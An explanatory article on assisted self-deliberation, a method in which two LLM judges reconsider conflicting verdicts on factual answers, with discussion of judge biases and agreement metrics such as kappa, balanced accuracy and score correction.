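# Assisted self-deliberation: bringing language-model judges into line with human raters on factual verification

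## What does a language-model judge do when it checks facts?

Assisted self-deliberation (ASD) is a procedure for aligning a language model's grades for factual answers with those people give. Two language models grade the same answers separately, then each reconsiders its own verdicts wherever they disagree. Alshaikh, Alghanmi and Jeawak (2025) introduced the procedure in *AraTable*, along with test questions about Arabic tables, and reported results nearly identical to those of human judges.

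An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades another model's answers. The model being graded is called the target model. The judge usually gets the question, the target model's answer and a rubric, the written rules for when an answer counts as correct. It often also gets a reference answer that the test's makers consider correct. The judge then returns a verdict, which can be a score or a written critique but in factual work is usually a label.

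*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical grading prompt for its test of 1,000 short factual questions. The judge reads a question, a reference answer and a reply, and picks one of three labels: correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children and the reference answer is Malia and Sasha, then "sasha and malia obama" is correct, "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. Most of the prompt's 1,124 words are examples like these and the rules behind them.

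*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents this ordinary kind of judging as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the verdict, $x$ is the answer being judged, and $C$ is the accompanying context (rubric, reference answer, worked examples). The judge can otherwise draw only on what it learned in training. If the reference answer is wrong, the judge has no way to look up the right one.

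Developers use language-model judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Alshaikh and colleagues collected five sets of answers to AraTable's 615 questions, about 3,000 answers in all. Nine native Arabic speakers graded them in three rounds, with later groups reviewing the work of earlier ones. A research team can't repeat that every time somebody changes a model, let alone continuously during training, where, as You and colleagues note, judges' verdicts now serve as reward signals.

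Simpler automatic methods, such as checking whether the reply matches the reference answer character for character, become unreliable when target models answer in their own words. Some models in the AraTable study replied "Indeed" or "This is a fact" when asked whether a statement was true. A program that looks for the word "True" would mark both replies wrong.

Language-model judges have become standard tools for grading. In 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It gives scale and consistency as the reasons to automate grading, but advises evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, say that expert graders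 are expensive and slow, but they also describe existing judges as biased and poorly aligned with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

Human raters' verdicts serve as the standard, and researchers call a judge "aligned" when it agrees with them on the task at hand. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) explain in *PromptOps* that this kind of alignment has nothing to do with whether the model is safe or well behaved in general. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the raters are right.

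### Three jobs under one name

"Factual verification" covers at least three jobs, and a judge that does one of them well may do another badly.

The simplest check is matching a reply to a reference answer. One AraTable question asks which city hosted the 1960 Summer Olympics, and the reference answer is Rome. Suppose a target model replies, "It was the Italian capital, Rome." The judge only has to read the two answers and decide whether they mean the same thing. It can do this without information about the Olympics or access to the table, because someone else has already established the fact.

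When a judge checks a reply against a supplied document, it has no reference answer to compare the reply with. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) include a test of this kind in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. A reply passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. They had to add another check because vague replies are easy to support. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter might answer that the company "faced challenges" that quarter. The annual report supports this, but the answer is too vague to be useful, so the judges disqualify it.

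Judges find this job hard. The two that Cheng and colleagues settled on agreed with human raters about 76 and 72 per cent of the time on 320 replies. The raters had accepted roughly 79 per cent of those replies, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them more often. (Cheng and colleagues picked their judges on a different measure, one that gives the rejected replies equal weight.)

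The most demanding job is checking a bare claim, because the system has to find the evidence before it can judge. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) give the invented example that the founder of Acme was born in France. Confirming this claim takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the third passage shares with the claim is "France", so a single search could easily miss that passage.

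A wrong verdict can come from bad searching or from bad use of what the search found, and Pavlíček and colleagues tried to separate the two. They first gave their system small collections of text in which almost any search would find the evidence. It still answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite answer, although the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the judge declined to decide on 15, and the system's own validation rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. When the same system had to search the full collections, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points.

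Alshaikh and colleagues tested ASD only on matching. A second model's disagreement might also help a judge that has misread a document or searched in the wrong place, but the AraTable results provide no evidence for or against this.

Test names are a poor guide to which job the judge is doing. In the "Search" part of the FACTS suite, the target model searches the web, and the judge only matches the reply to a reference answer. The label "fact verification" on a third of AraTable's questions is similarly misleading, because the judge does not check facts against a table on these questions.

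The judge checks whether a target model's reply agrees with a reference answer, and doesn't verify the fact itself. In AraTable, fact verification is a type of question that asks the target model whether a statement about a table is true. The judge's verdict is True if the reply is correct and False if it is wrong. For example, one statement is that Japan hosted the Winter Olympics twice before 1980, and the reference answer is False. The judge should therefore give the verdict True to the reply "No, that is incorrect" and False to the reply "True". The other questions ask the target model to look up an entry or reason over several, and the judge grades those replies with the same kind of reference answer and the same rubric.

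### Why judges and raters disagree

A language-model judge and a human rater sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same reply, even when both have the same reference answer and rubric.

Often the judge is too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compares one judge's verdicts with those of human raters on the same model's answers. The judge and the raters agreed in 88.3 per cent of cases. In 10.8 per cent the judge rejected an answer that the raters had accepted, and in only 0.9 per cent it accepted one that they had rejected. Typically, the answers it wrongly rejected fitted the facts but were less specific than they might have been. The raters therefore marked 72 per cent of the answers correct and the judge only 62 per cent, which is a large difference for a leaderboard score.

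A strict judge's objection may even be correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) includes an answer stating that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images. Two of three raters called it entirely accurate and the third called it mostly accurate. The judge, a DeepSeek model, objected that LED televisions are really LCD televisions with LED backlighting. That is true, but the raters evidently didn't think it mattered.

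The opposite failing is leniency, which is worst when the judge has no reference answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without one tend to give wrong answers too much credit. A judge that doesn't know the answer has little to go on except whether the reply looks plausible. Supplying a reference answer helps, but if a question has several good answers and the reference lists only some of them, a judge that relies on it alone may mark down a correct reply that isn't listed.

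A reference answer doesn't rule out leniency either. Qwen, one of the two judges in the AraTable study, had the reference answers and still gave Jais, an Arabic-centred target model, more credit than the human raters did. The excess was two or three percentage points on tables from Wikipedia and five to seven on tables from other real-world sources.

Kleinkop and colleagues list verbosity and fluency among the known biases of judges, meaning that a reply's style affects its grade independently of its quality. AraTable contains a natural test of this, because Jais tended to give long replies despite the instruction to answer briefly. Alshaikh and colleagues kept the full replies, had two people extract the short answer from each, and submitted both versions for grading under separate labels. Both versions contained the same underlying answer, so they should have received the same grade.

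The human raters marked 49 per cent of Jais's answers on the Wikipedia tables correct in both the short and full versions. Qwen marked 51 per cent of the short answers and 52 per cent of the full ones correct, so length doesn't explain its generous grading of Jais. The other judge, 4O (OpenAI's GPT-4o), marked 46 per cent of the short answers correct but only 34 per cent of the full ones, so the padding lowered Jais's score by 12 points.

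A judge checking a number needs a rule for how close is close enough. One question in the SimpleQA test asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 across 54 United Nations missions and agencies. The reference answer is 8,282, and a target model replied 8,333. The original rubric required a number to be right to the last significant figure, so the judge marked the reply incorrect. Under the same rule, it failed a reply that missed Edinburgh Castle's visitor count for that year by 46, out of more than two million. The judge applied the rule correctly in both cases, but Haas and colleagues thought the rule was bad and replaced it with an acceptable range for each question. The range for the UN question is 8,199 to 8,365, so the reply now passes.

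To find the weak spots, the researchers had a judge grade each reply ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and then read the replies on which the ten grades were most divided. Recurring patterns included approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information attached, claims that the information didn't exist or was hard to find, and hedging. A reasonable person might also want to ask what the rule is for grading such replies.

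Human raters have an advantage in such cases because they can pick up unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives an example from essay grading, where trained raters scored grammar against what was normal for that population of writers. The judges had the same written descriptions of each level, but these didn't include the norm, which the raters could only have learned in training. Unwritten habits can also make raters stricter. On one criterion for dialogue, whether a reply is understandable, two of three raters were stricter than the written text required.

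AraTable's rubric is fairly detailed. It treats "around 40", "40" and "forty years" as equivalent, and does the same for "25%" and "0.25". It accepts the name of a city or university only if the target model gives it in Arabic, since a name in another language might mean the model used something other than the table. A judge without that rule would presumably accept "Rome" in English, and would disagree with the raters only because it lacked the rule.

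The rule for numbers conflicts with its own example. Under the rule, two values match if they differ by no more than 0.005, but the example accepts 1.883 for 1.889, a difference of 0.006. Whether a judge accepts that reply therefore depends on whether it follows the rule or the example.

Percentages are harder to judge. In one case the reference answer was 4.51% and the target model replied 4.50%. 4O at first marked the reply wrong, while Qwen marked it right. As written, the figures differ by 0.01, which is outside the tolerance. But if "25%" and "0.25" count as the same number, the figures become 0.0451 and 0.0450, which differ by 0.0001 and are well within the tolerance. Each judge's first verdict therefore has some support in the rubric.

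## How does assisted self-deliberation work?

Assisted self-deliberation gives each judge one chance to reconsider the verdicts that a second judge contradicted. Alshaikh and colleagues ran it with 4O and Qwen in six steps:

1. Each judge grades all the answers on its own, with the reference answers and rubric that the human raters used. It marks every answer True (correct) or False (wrong).
2. The researchers replace the judges' names with numbers, so that 4O becomes Judge 1 and Qwen becomes Judge 2.
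3. They compare the two sets of verdicts and list the answers on which the judges disagree. This list is the disagreement set.
4. Each judge works through the list, three conflicts per prompt. For each conflict it sees its own verdict and the other judge's verdict (the peer label), but not the other judge's reasoning.
5. It looks for the rubric rules that support or oppose each verdict, so it has to consider the case for the peer label as well as for its own.
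6. It either maintains its verdict or revises it, and gives a reason.

The judges never see the human raters' verdicts, and they never return to the answers on which they agreed.

Both judges work from the first-round verdicts, without access to each other's second-round verdicts, so ASD doesn't guarantee agreement. The judges agree if only one revises its verdict. If neither does, the conflict remains, and if both do, they swap verdicts. The procedure therefore produces two sets of grades, and a team that wants a single score has to choose one. Alshaikh and colleagues report both sets, and argue that a second judge is worth consulting even when only one judge determines the final grade.

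The second round requires few model calls. If the disagreement set contains $D$ answers, each judge needs $D/3$ prompts, rounded up. Suppose two judges grade 100 answers one at a time and disagree on 14. They make 200 calls in the first round and 10 in the second, five each. No second-round prompt depends on the reply to another, so all ten can run at once. In a debate, each judge has to wait for the other's latest message. Alshaikh and colleagues say they chose this design partly because it saves time and coordination.

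Their own disagreement set was fairly large. On the Wikipedia tables, Qwen accepted 52 per cent of Jais's full answers and 4O only 34 per cent, so the two disagreed on at least 18 per cent of them. Adding up such differences over all the target models and tables gives at least 160 conflicts among 3,075 answers, or more than 50 prompts for each judge. The true number was probably higher, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in these percentages.

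Anyone who rebuilds the procedure also has to decide how to handle replies that contain no clear decision. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 models that reconsidered their own answers. One model, OLMo-3-7B, had to reply KEEP or CHANGE on 1,319 maths problems, and it had 533 right both before and after. It explicitly chose KEEP 869 times, but in another 432 cases Zhang's program kept the old answer by default. A judge that appears to rarely change its answers may therefore just be writing replies that the program can't use.

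Unreadable replies can also make revision look more effective than it is. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) found in *The Calibration Floor* that when a scoring program often couldn't extract a model's answers and therefore marked them wrong, changes in readability affected the score more than changes in the answers themselves. If a judge's first verdict is missing and the second round supplies one, that will look like a correction even though the judge hasn't revised a verdict.

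### Why withhold the peer's reasoning?

Alshaikh and colleagues describe the peer label as a "failure flag", a warning that prompts the judge to criticise its own verdict. A judge that marked an answer True learns from the flag only that the other judge marked it False. Any new argument has to come from the judge's own rereading of the answer and the rubric.

In Alshaikh and colleagues' printed example, the judge's own earlier verdict also appears as a label without any reasoning. The judge's defence of that verdict is therefore a new argument, which may have little to do with how it reached the verdict.

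Withholding the peer's reasoning could hurt, because the judge won't receive an explanation that might point out a rule it overlooked. It could also help, because a plausible argument for the wrong verdict can't change a correct one.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested this trade-off on multiple-choice questions rather than grading. Five copies of GPT-4o, the model behind the 4O judge, answered each question separately. When they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions, in which it saw nothing from the other copies, only their answers, or their answers and reasoning.

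The copies were initially right on these questions 36.9 per cent of the time. This rose to 42.2 per cent when they reconsidered alone, 44.5 per cent when they saw the others' answers, and 45.9 per cent when they also saw the reasoning. Most of the improvement came from reconsidering alone. Compared with showing only the answers, showing the reasoning too added 1.4 points but increased the whole procedure's use of tokens (the word fragments that models process) by about 55 per cent.

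A wrong answer was also much more misleading when an argument came with it. In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues told GPT-4o that its earlier answer was the correct option and showed it a single peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64 per cent of cases when it saw the answer alone, and in 87 per cent when it also saw a plausible argument. With the same materials, adding the argument raised adoption from 20 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. These rates don't show how often models would be misled in ordinary use, because Hao and colleagues selected cases in which GPT-4o looked easy to mislead. They do suggest that withholding the reasoning is sensible if the peer is often wrong, although the answer alone can mislead too.

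An ASD judge is in much the same position as GPT-4o in that experiment. It sees one verdict labelled as its own and an opposing one, with no indication of which is right. Alshaikh and colleagues didn't test what happens when the judge reconsiders alone. Hao and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o changed 37 per cent of their answers in that condition, so 4O and Qwen might have revised many of the same verdicts without seeing a peer label. The second judge would still have been useful for choosing which verdicts to reconsider.

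The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when Hao and colleagues asked it to answer again, and 16.7 per cent when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. ASD's instruction to find rules for and against both verdicts is more demanding than either of those requests, and its effect on how often judges revise is unknown.

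Putting three conflicts in one prompt may make the judge less accurate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check medical and scientific answers against several criteria, either one per prompt or all together. Accuracy was lower with all the criteria together in seven of eight comparisons, and the smaller of the two judges also became more lenient. The effect was much weaker for the larger judge. It may not carry over to ASD, which combines separate answers in a prompt rather than criteria for the same answer. Sending conflicts one at a time would be an easy way to check, and in the example of 14 conflicts would take 28 second-round calls instead of 10.

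Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the judge wrote its critique before or after its verdict. Judges that wrote the critique first were stricter, and the weaker judge may have let an inaccurate critique sway its verdict. ASD has the judge analyse the rules before its final decision, so it could be open to the same problem. (The standard of accuracy in these comparisons was a majority vote of three stronger models, with no human raters.)

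### The 4.51 per cent example

Alshaikh and colleagues give one example of a conflict, in which 4O had marked a reply of 4.50% False and Qwen had marked it True. The reference answer was 4.51%.

In the second round, both judges applied Rule 3, which sets a tolerance of 0.005 for numbers. 4O calculated a difference of 0.01, which exceeds the tolerance, and kept its verdict. Qwen, writing in Arabic, made the same calculation, concluded that the rule supported the other judge's verdict, and changed its own to False.

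This holds only if the judge compares the figures as percentages. As fractions, they are well within the tolerance. Neither judge's reason for its final decision includes this point.

Both readings have awkward results. If percentages count as fractions, a tolerance of 0.005 is half a percentage point, and a judge should accept anything from 4.01% to 5.01%. If percentages are taken as written, the judge has to reject a reply that is off by 0.01, or one part in 451. The rubric's own example allows a difference of 0.006, but that is still less than 0.01.

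The two judges end up agreeing, but the printed example doesn't include the human raters' verdict. If the raters rejected the reply, Qwen's revision was corrective, meaning that it moved toward their verdict. If they accepted it, the revision was corrupting, because Qwen had been right to begin with.

An alternative is to treat the conflict as a fault in the rubric and fix the rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried this with five judges. They split each rubric into clauses, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewriting the same number of other clauses did little, so they had evidently found the right ones.

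However, the judges' agreement with human experts didn't measurably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, the rewriting didn't clearly improve either kind of agreement. A clearer Rule 3 would probably stop Qwen and 4O from disagreeing about percentages, but it would bring them closer to the human raters only if it matched the convention the raters used.

### What can the second round gain?

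The possible gain is a matter of arithmetic. Take the human raters' verdict on each answer as the right one, and measure a judge by its item-level agreement, the share of answers on which it gives the same verdict as the raters. Since the only verdicts are True and False, exactly one judge is right on every conflict. After ASD, a judge's item-level agreement is

$$P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{disagree}) \times q$$

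Here $P(\text{both right})$ is the share of answers that both judges graded correctly in the first round, $P(\text{disagree})$ is the share in the disagreement set, and $q$ is the chance that the judge's final verdict on a conflict is right. Shared errors, the answers that both judges got wrong, add nothing because ASD never reopens an answer the judges agreed on.

Suppose judges A and B grade 100 answers. A gets 10 wrong and B gets 12 wrong, including 4 shared errors. The first round then looks like this:

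| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 82 | 8 |
| A wrong | 6 | 4 |

The disagreement set contains 14 answers, and A was right on 8 of them. A starts with 90 right verdicts and finishes with $82 + 14q$, where $q$ is the share of conflicts it decides correctly, so it gains only if $q$ is above 8/14, or about 57 per cent. Its final total can range from 82, if it decides every conflict wrongly, to 96, if it decides every conflict correctly. It cannot exceed 96 because of the 4 shared errors.

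B starts with 88 right verdicts and was right on only 6 of the 14 conflicts, so it gains if its $q$ is above 6/14, or about 43 per cent. If both judges settled each conflict at random, both would average 89, which would raise B's score and lower A's. The better judge has more to lose from reconsidering, and if A always adopted B's verdict, its score would fall to 88.

It helps to separate the two chances that $q$ combines, that of keeping a right answer and that of fixing a wrong one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already split a model's accuracy after revision in this way. If A fixes a fraction $r$ of its 6 wrong verdicts in the disagreement set and spoils a fraction $d$ of its 8 right ones, its accuracy rises when $6r > 8d$. For example, if A fixes three wrong verdicts, its accuracy still rises if it spoils two right ones, but not if it spoils three.

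With ASD, $r$ only has to be more than one and a third times $d$. If A reconsidered all 100 verdicts, $r$ would have to be more than nine times $d$, because A would be risking 90 right verdicts for the chance to correct 10 wrong ones.

Zhang found a model that did not meet the harder condition. When Llama-3.1-70B reconsidered its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions, it corrected 35 per cent of the wrong ones and made only 5.4 per cent of the right ones wrong. But most of its original answers were right, so it made 159 answers wrong and corrected only 122, and its accuracy fell.

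Chen and colleagues give a general formula for procedures that select some answers for a second look:

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,T\,r - a\,F\,d$$

$\Delta$ is the change in accuracy, $a$ is the initial accuracy, and $T$ and $F$ are the shares of wrong and right answers that the procedure selects. Chen and colleagues selected answers in which the model had low confidence, while ASD selects those on which the peer disagrees. Judge B disagrees with 60 per cent of judge A's wrong answers ($T = 6/10$) and just under 9 per cent of its right ones ($F = 8/90$). The change is therefore $0.06r - 0.08d$, which gives the same condition as before.

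The second judge is therefore useful as a filter, even if its label doesn't help A decide. The comparison with reconsidering everything assumes that $r$ and $d$ stay the same, which is doubtful because answers on which two judges disagree are probably harder than average, and A may be more likely to change a correct verdict to a wrong one on those than on easy answers.

The arithmetic also depends on having only two labels. With three labels, as in SimpleQA Verified, two judges can disagree and both be wrong. This also happens in multiple-choice tests, where Hao and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the GPT-4o copies that were wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right answer. An ASD judge always sees the right verdict, provided the raters are right.

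When a team chooses a second judge, a higher ceiling can come with a greater risk that A will abandon correct verdicts. Suppose that A's peer is a weaker judge, C, which gets 20 answers wrong but shares only one error with A. A's ceiling rises from 96 to 99, because C disagrees with it on nine of its ten errors. But C also disagrees with 19 of A's correct verdicts, which brings the disagreement set to 28 answers. A has to decide more than 19 of those correctly, or about 68 per cent, to improve its score.

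## How is the gap between a judge and human raters measured?

Alshaikh and colleagues measured ASD by comparing totals, whereas the arithmetic of the second round uses verdicts on individual answers. A target model's assigned accuracy is the share of its answers that a judge, or the human raters, marked correct. The signed gap is the judge's figure minus the raters'. If the raters accept 60 per cent of a model's answers and the judge accepts 55 per cent, the signed gap is −0.05, or minus five percentage points. The judge is stricter than the raters overall if the gap is negative and more lenient if it is positive.

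For a judge that grades $K$ target models, the mean absolute gap is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} |\Delta_k|$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the signed gap for model $k$. Taking absolute values stops a gap of +0.05 on one model from cancelling a gap of −0.05 on another.

Judges with the same mean absolute gap can still make very different errors. Suppose one judge scores each of five models 0.03 too low. Its mean absolute gap is 0.03, and it ranks the models in the same order as the raters do. Another judge matches the raters on four models but scores the fifth 0.15 too low. Its mean absolute gap is also 0.03, but it might rank the best model last.

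### Errors in opposite directions

Taking absolute values doesn't prevent cancellation within a single target model's score. Each answer falls into one of four groups:

| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | $a$ | $b$ |
| Judge rejects | $c$ | $d$ |

Across $n$ answers, the judge's assigned accuracy is $(a+b)/n$ and the raters' is $(a+c)/n$, so the signed gap is $(b-c)/n$. Item-level agreement is $1-(b+c)/n$. The two kinds of error offset each other in the gap, but both lower agreement.

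If the raters accept 191 of 390 answers, and the judge accepts 20 that they rejected and rejects 20 that they accepted, the judge also accepts 191. The signed gap is zero, but the judge and the raters disagree on 40 answers, so item-level agreement is 350/390, or 89.7 per cent.

A small gap doesn't prove that the judge agrees with the raters. If the judge rejected all 191 answers that the raters accepted, and accepted 191 of the 199 that they rejected, the gap would be zero because both had accepted 191 answers, yet they would agree on only eight of the 390. A large gap does prove disagreement, since a gap of ten points requires different verdicts on at least a tenth of the answers.

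This matters for ASD because a second round can close the gap while making the verdicts worse. Suppose a judge starts with $b=10$ and $c=30$, which gives a gap of −5.1 points and agreement of 89.7 per cent. It then reconsiders and accepts 20 more answers, all of which the raters had rejected. Now $b$ and $c$ are both 30, so the gap is zero, but all 20 revisions were corrupting and agreement has fallen to 84.6 per cent.

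### Agreement beyond chance

Item-level agreement avoids the cancellation problem but can be high for a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones. If the raters accept 79 per cent of a model's answers, a judge that accepts everything agrees with them 79 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the judge and the raters actually agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck if they gave verdicts independently, each at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the judge that accepts everything gets 0.

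In the example of 390 answers, the judge and the raters each accept 49 per cent and reject 51 per cent. By chance they would both accept about 24 per cent of the answers and both reject about 26 per cent, so $p_e$ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore $(0.897-0.500)/(1-0.500)$, or about 0.79.

Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Unjamming Deferrals*, report both gaps and kappas for the same replies. They built JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three human raters and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its replies from 0 to 2. On groundedness, which is whether the bot's policy documents support a reply, the raters averaged 1.632 and the judge 1.667. That gap of 0.035 is tiny, but kappa was only 0.40, and the judge matched the raters' consensus on 28 of 39 replies. (The raters' average kappa with one another was 0.87.)

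On correctness, the gap was 0.202, kappa was 0.144, and the judge matched the consensus on 18 of 43 replies. Anyone who looked only at the gaps would have found the problem with correctness but missed most of the disagreement about groundedness. The samples are small. The kappas are also weighted to give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't directly comparable with kappas for true/false verdicts.

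On a common scale, kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These labels are only conventions. Farinas and colleagues call a kappa of 0.400 "moderate" and one of 0.389 "fair", although the difference is negligible.

Correlation, another popular measure, doesn't detect constant harshness or leniency, so a judge that always scores answers a little lower than the raters can correlate with them perfectly. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) had 54 language-model judges compare 1,994 replies with reference answers, the same method the AraTable judges used. Three experts also scored each reply. Thirty-six judges reached a correlation of 0.80 with the experts' average score, but only 27 of them also passed a test based on kappa.

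A judge passed that test if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the average kappa between pairs of experts, which was 0.801. With the more usual cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 judges would have passed instead of 27. The standard deviation was calculated from only three pairs of experts.

With true/false verdicts, a perfect correlation across answers would mean that the judge and the raters gave identical verdicts. When researchers correlate the scores of whole models instead, the correlation can be perfect even though the scores differ. For example, a judge that scores every model ten percentage points lower than the raters do has a perfect correlation with them and a mean absolute gap of 0.10.

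Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on three tests in which the judge picks the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, a widely used test based on human preferences, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. GPT-4o, for example, had 83 per cent raw agreement but a kappa of 0.45.

Chance agreement can't explain all of that fall. Norman and colleagues put it at about a third on MT-Bench, since there are three possible labels (one reply wins, the other wins, or they tie). At that rate, 83 per cent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.75. The rest of the fall probably comes from ties, which their raw agreement figures leave out. RewardBench gives a cleaner comparison because one reply is always the better one. GPT-4o's 88 per cent agreement there became a kappa of 0.75, and the average fall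 was about ten points.

The judges' ranking also depended on the test. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where judges must pick the objectively correct reply. All 21 judges fell within a range of 13.5 points on MT-Bench, so small differences there moved a judge several places.

A judge's agreement with itself cannot replace any of these measures, because a judge can make the same mistakes every time, as Qwen 3 8B did. Its reliability was 0.992, close to the maximum of 1, when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons. But it also had the strongest tendency of the 21 judges to favour a reply because of its position in the prompt, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289.

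Norman and colleagues want kappa to be the main measure for judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue against it because kappa changes with the share of correct answers even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose a judge agrees with the raters on 90 per cent of answers and accepts the same share as they do. Kappa is 0.80 if that share is 50 per cent, 0.70 if it is 79 per cent, and slightly below zero if it is 95 per cent. Kappa is still useful for detecting a judge that accepts nearly everything, but a difference in kappa between two target models may come from their shares of correct answers rather than from the judge.

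### Two error rates

It is more informative to measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the chance that the judge accepts an answer the raters accepted. Specificity, $q_0$, is the chance that it rejects an answer they rejected. If $p$ is the accuracy that the raters assigned to a target model, the judge accepts a share

$$\hat{p} = p\,q_1 + (1-p)(1-q_0)$$

of the answers. The first term covers good answers that it rightly accepts, and the other covers bad answers that it lets through. Subtracting $p$ gives the expected signed gap:

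$$\hat{p} - p = (1-p)(1-q_0) - p(1-q_1)$$

These two terms are the expected values of $b/n$ and $c/n$ from the table of verdicts.

The gap therefore depends on the target model as well as the judge. For a strong model with $p=0.79$, a judge with $q_1$ and $q_0$ both at 0.95 wrongly rejects 3.95 per cent of all answers and wrongly accepts 1.05 per cent, so the gap is −0.029. For a weak model with $p=0.31$, the same judge wrongly rejects 1.55 per cent and wrongly accepts 3.45 per cent, so the gap is +0.019. The judge looks harsh on the strong model, which produces more good answers that can be wrongly rejected, and lenient on the weak one.

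AraTable's human raters gave the best and worst target models accuracies of 0.79 and 0.31 on two of its datasets. Before ASD, Qwen tended to score the stronger models slightly low and Jais slightly high, which Alshaikh and colleagues describe as a positive bias towards Jais. If Qwen's error rates were the same for every model, they could produce much the same pattern without any bias towards Jais.

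A judge can have a small gap and high agreement while missing most wrong answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 language models as judges of feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy was still high because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid.

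A small signed gap and high agreement can be misleading. With $q_1=0.96$, $q_0=0.25$ and $p=0.925$, the formulas give a signed gap of about +0.02 and item-level agreement of 91 per cent, although the judge misses three quarters of the bad answers. Kappa is only about 0.24. The same judge would give a score above 81 per cent to a model that was right 31 per cent of the time.

Jain and colleagues' judges had a harder task than AraTable's, because feedback on a program can be valid in many ways and they had no single reference answer to match. But the results still mean that a small gap on strong target models is weak evidence of how a judge will rate weak ones.

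Imperfect judges also shrink the differences between models. If two models' true accuracies differ by $\Delta p$, their expected scores from the judge differ by

$$\Delta \hat{p} = (q_1 + q_0 - 1)\,\Delta p$$

With both rates at 0.95, the factor is 0.9, so the 48-point difference between the strong and weak models above shrinks to 43 points. With rates of 0.96 and 0.25, the factor is 0.21, and a ten-point difference shrinks to about two points.

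Farinas and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the compressed version of JAMN Bot's language model with the full version. The raters' average correctness score rose from 1.240 to 1.434. The judge's rose from 1.442 to about 1.48, averaged over three runs, so the judge missed most of the improvement that the raters saw.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of $q_1$ and $q_0$, because it ranks judges in the same order as this shrinking factor and doesn't change with the share of correct answers. In one of their examples, two judges looked for rule violations, which made up 8.3 per cent of cases. Judge A caught 76 per cent of the violations and cleared 85 per cent of the harmless cases, while Judge B caught 57 per cent and cleared 92 per cent. B has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90 per cent to 85, because harmless cases are so common,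 but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75.

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that was best at ranking models 75 per cent of the time, against 67.5 per cent for ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy can still pick the wrong judge because it ignores random noise. Judge A preserves more of the true difference between two models than judge B does, but its extra false alarms add noise that cancels most of the advantage.

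### Correcting the judge's score

If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are known, the equation for $\hat{p}$ can be turned round to recover the raters' figure from the judge's:

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the strong model, the judge with rates of 0.95 gives a score of 0.761, which the formula corrects to $(0.761-0.05)/0.9 = 0.79$. For the weak model, it corrects 0.329 to 0.31. The formula requires $q_0+q_1$ to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the judge accepts good and bad answers equally often, so its score doesn't depend on the model's accuracy.

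The formula dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adapted it for language-model judges. The formula requires estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$, which come from a calibration set of answers that both the judge and human raters have graded. The good answers are used to estimate $q_1$ and the bad ones to estimate $q_0$.

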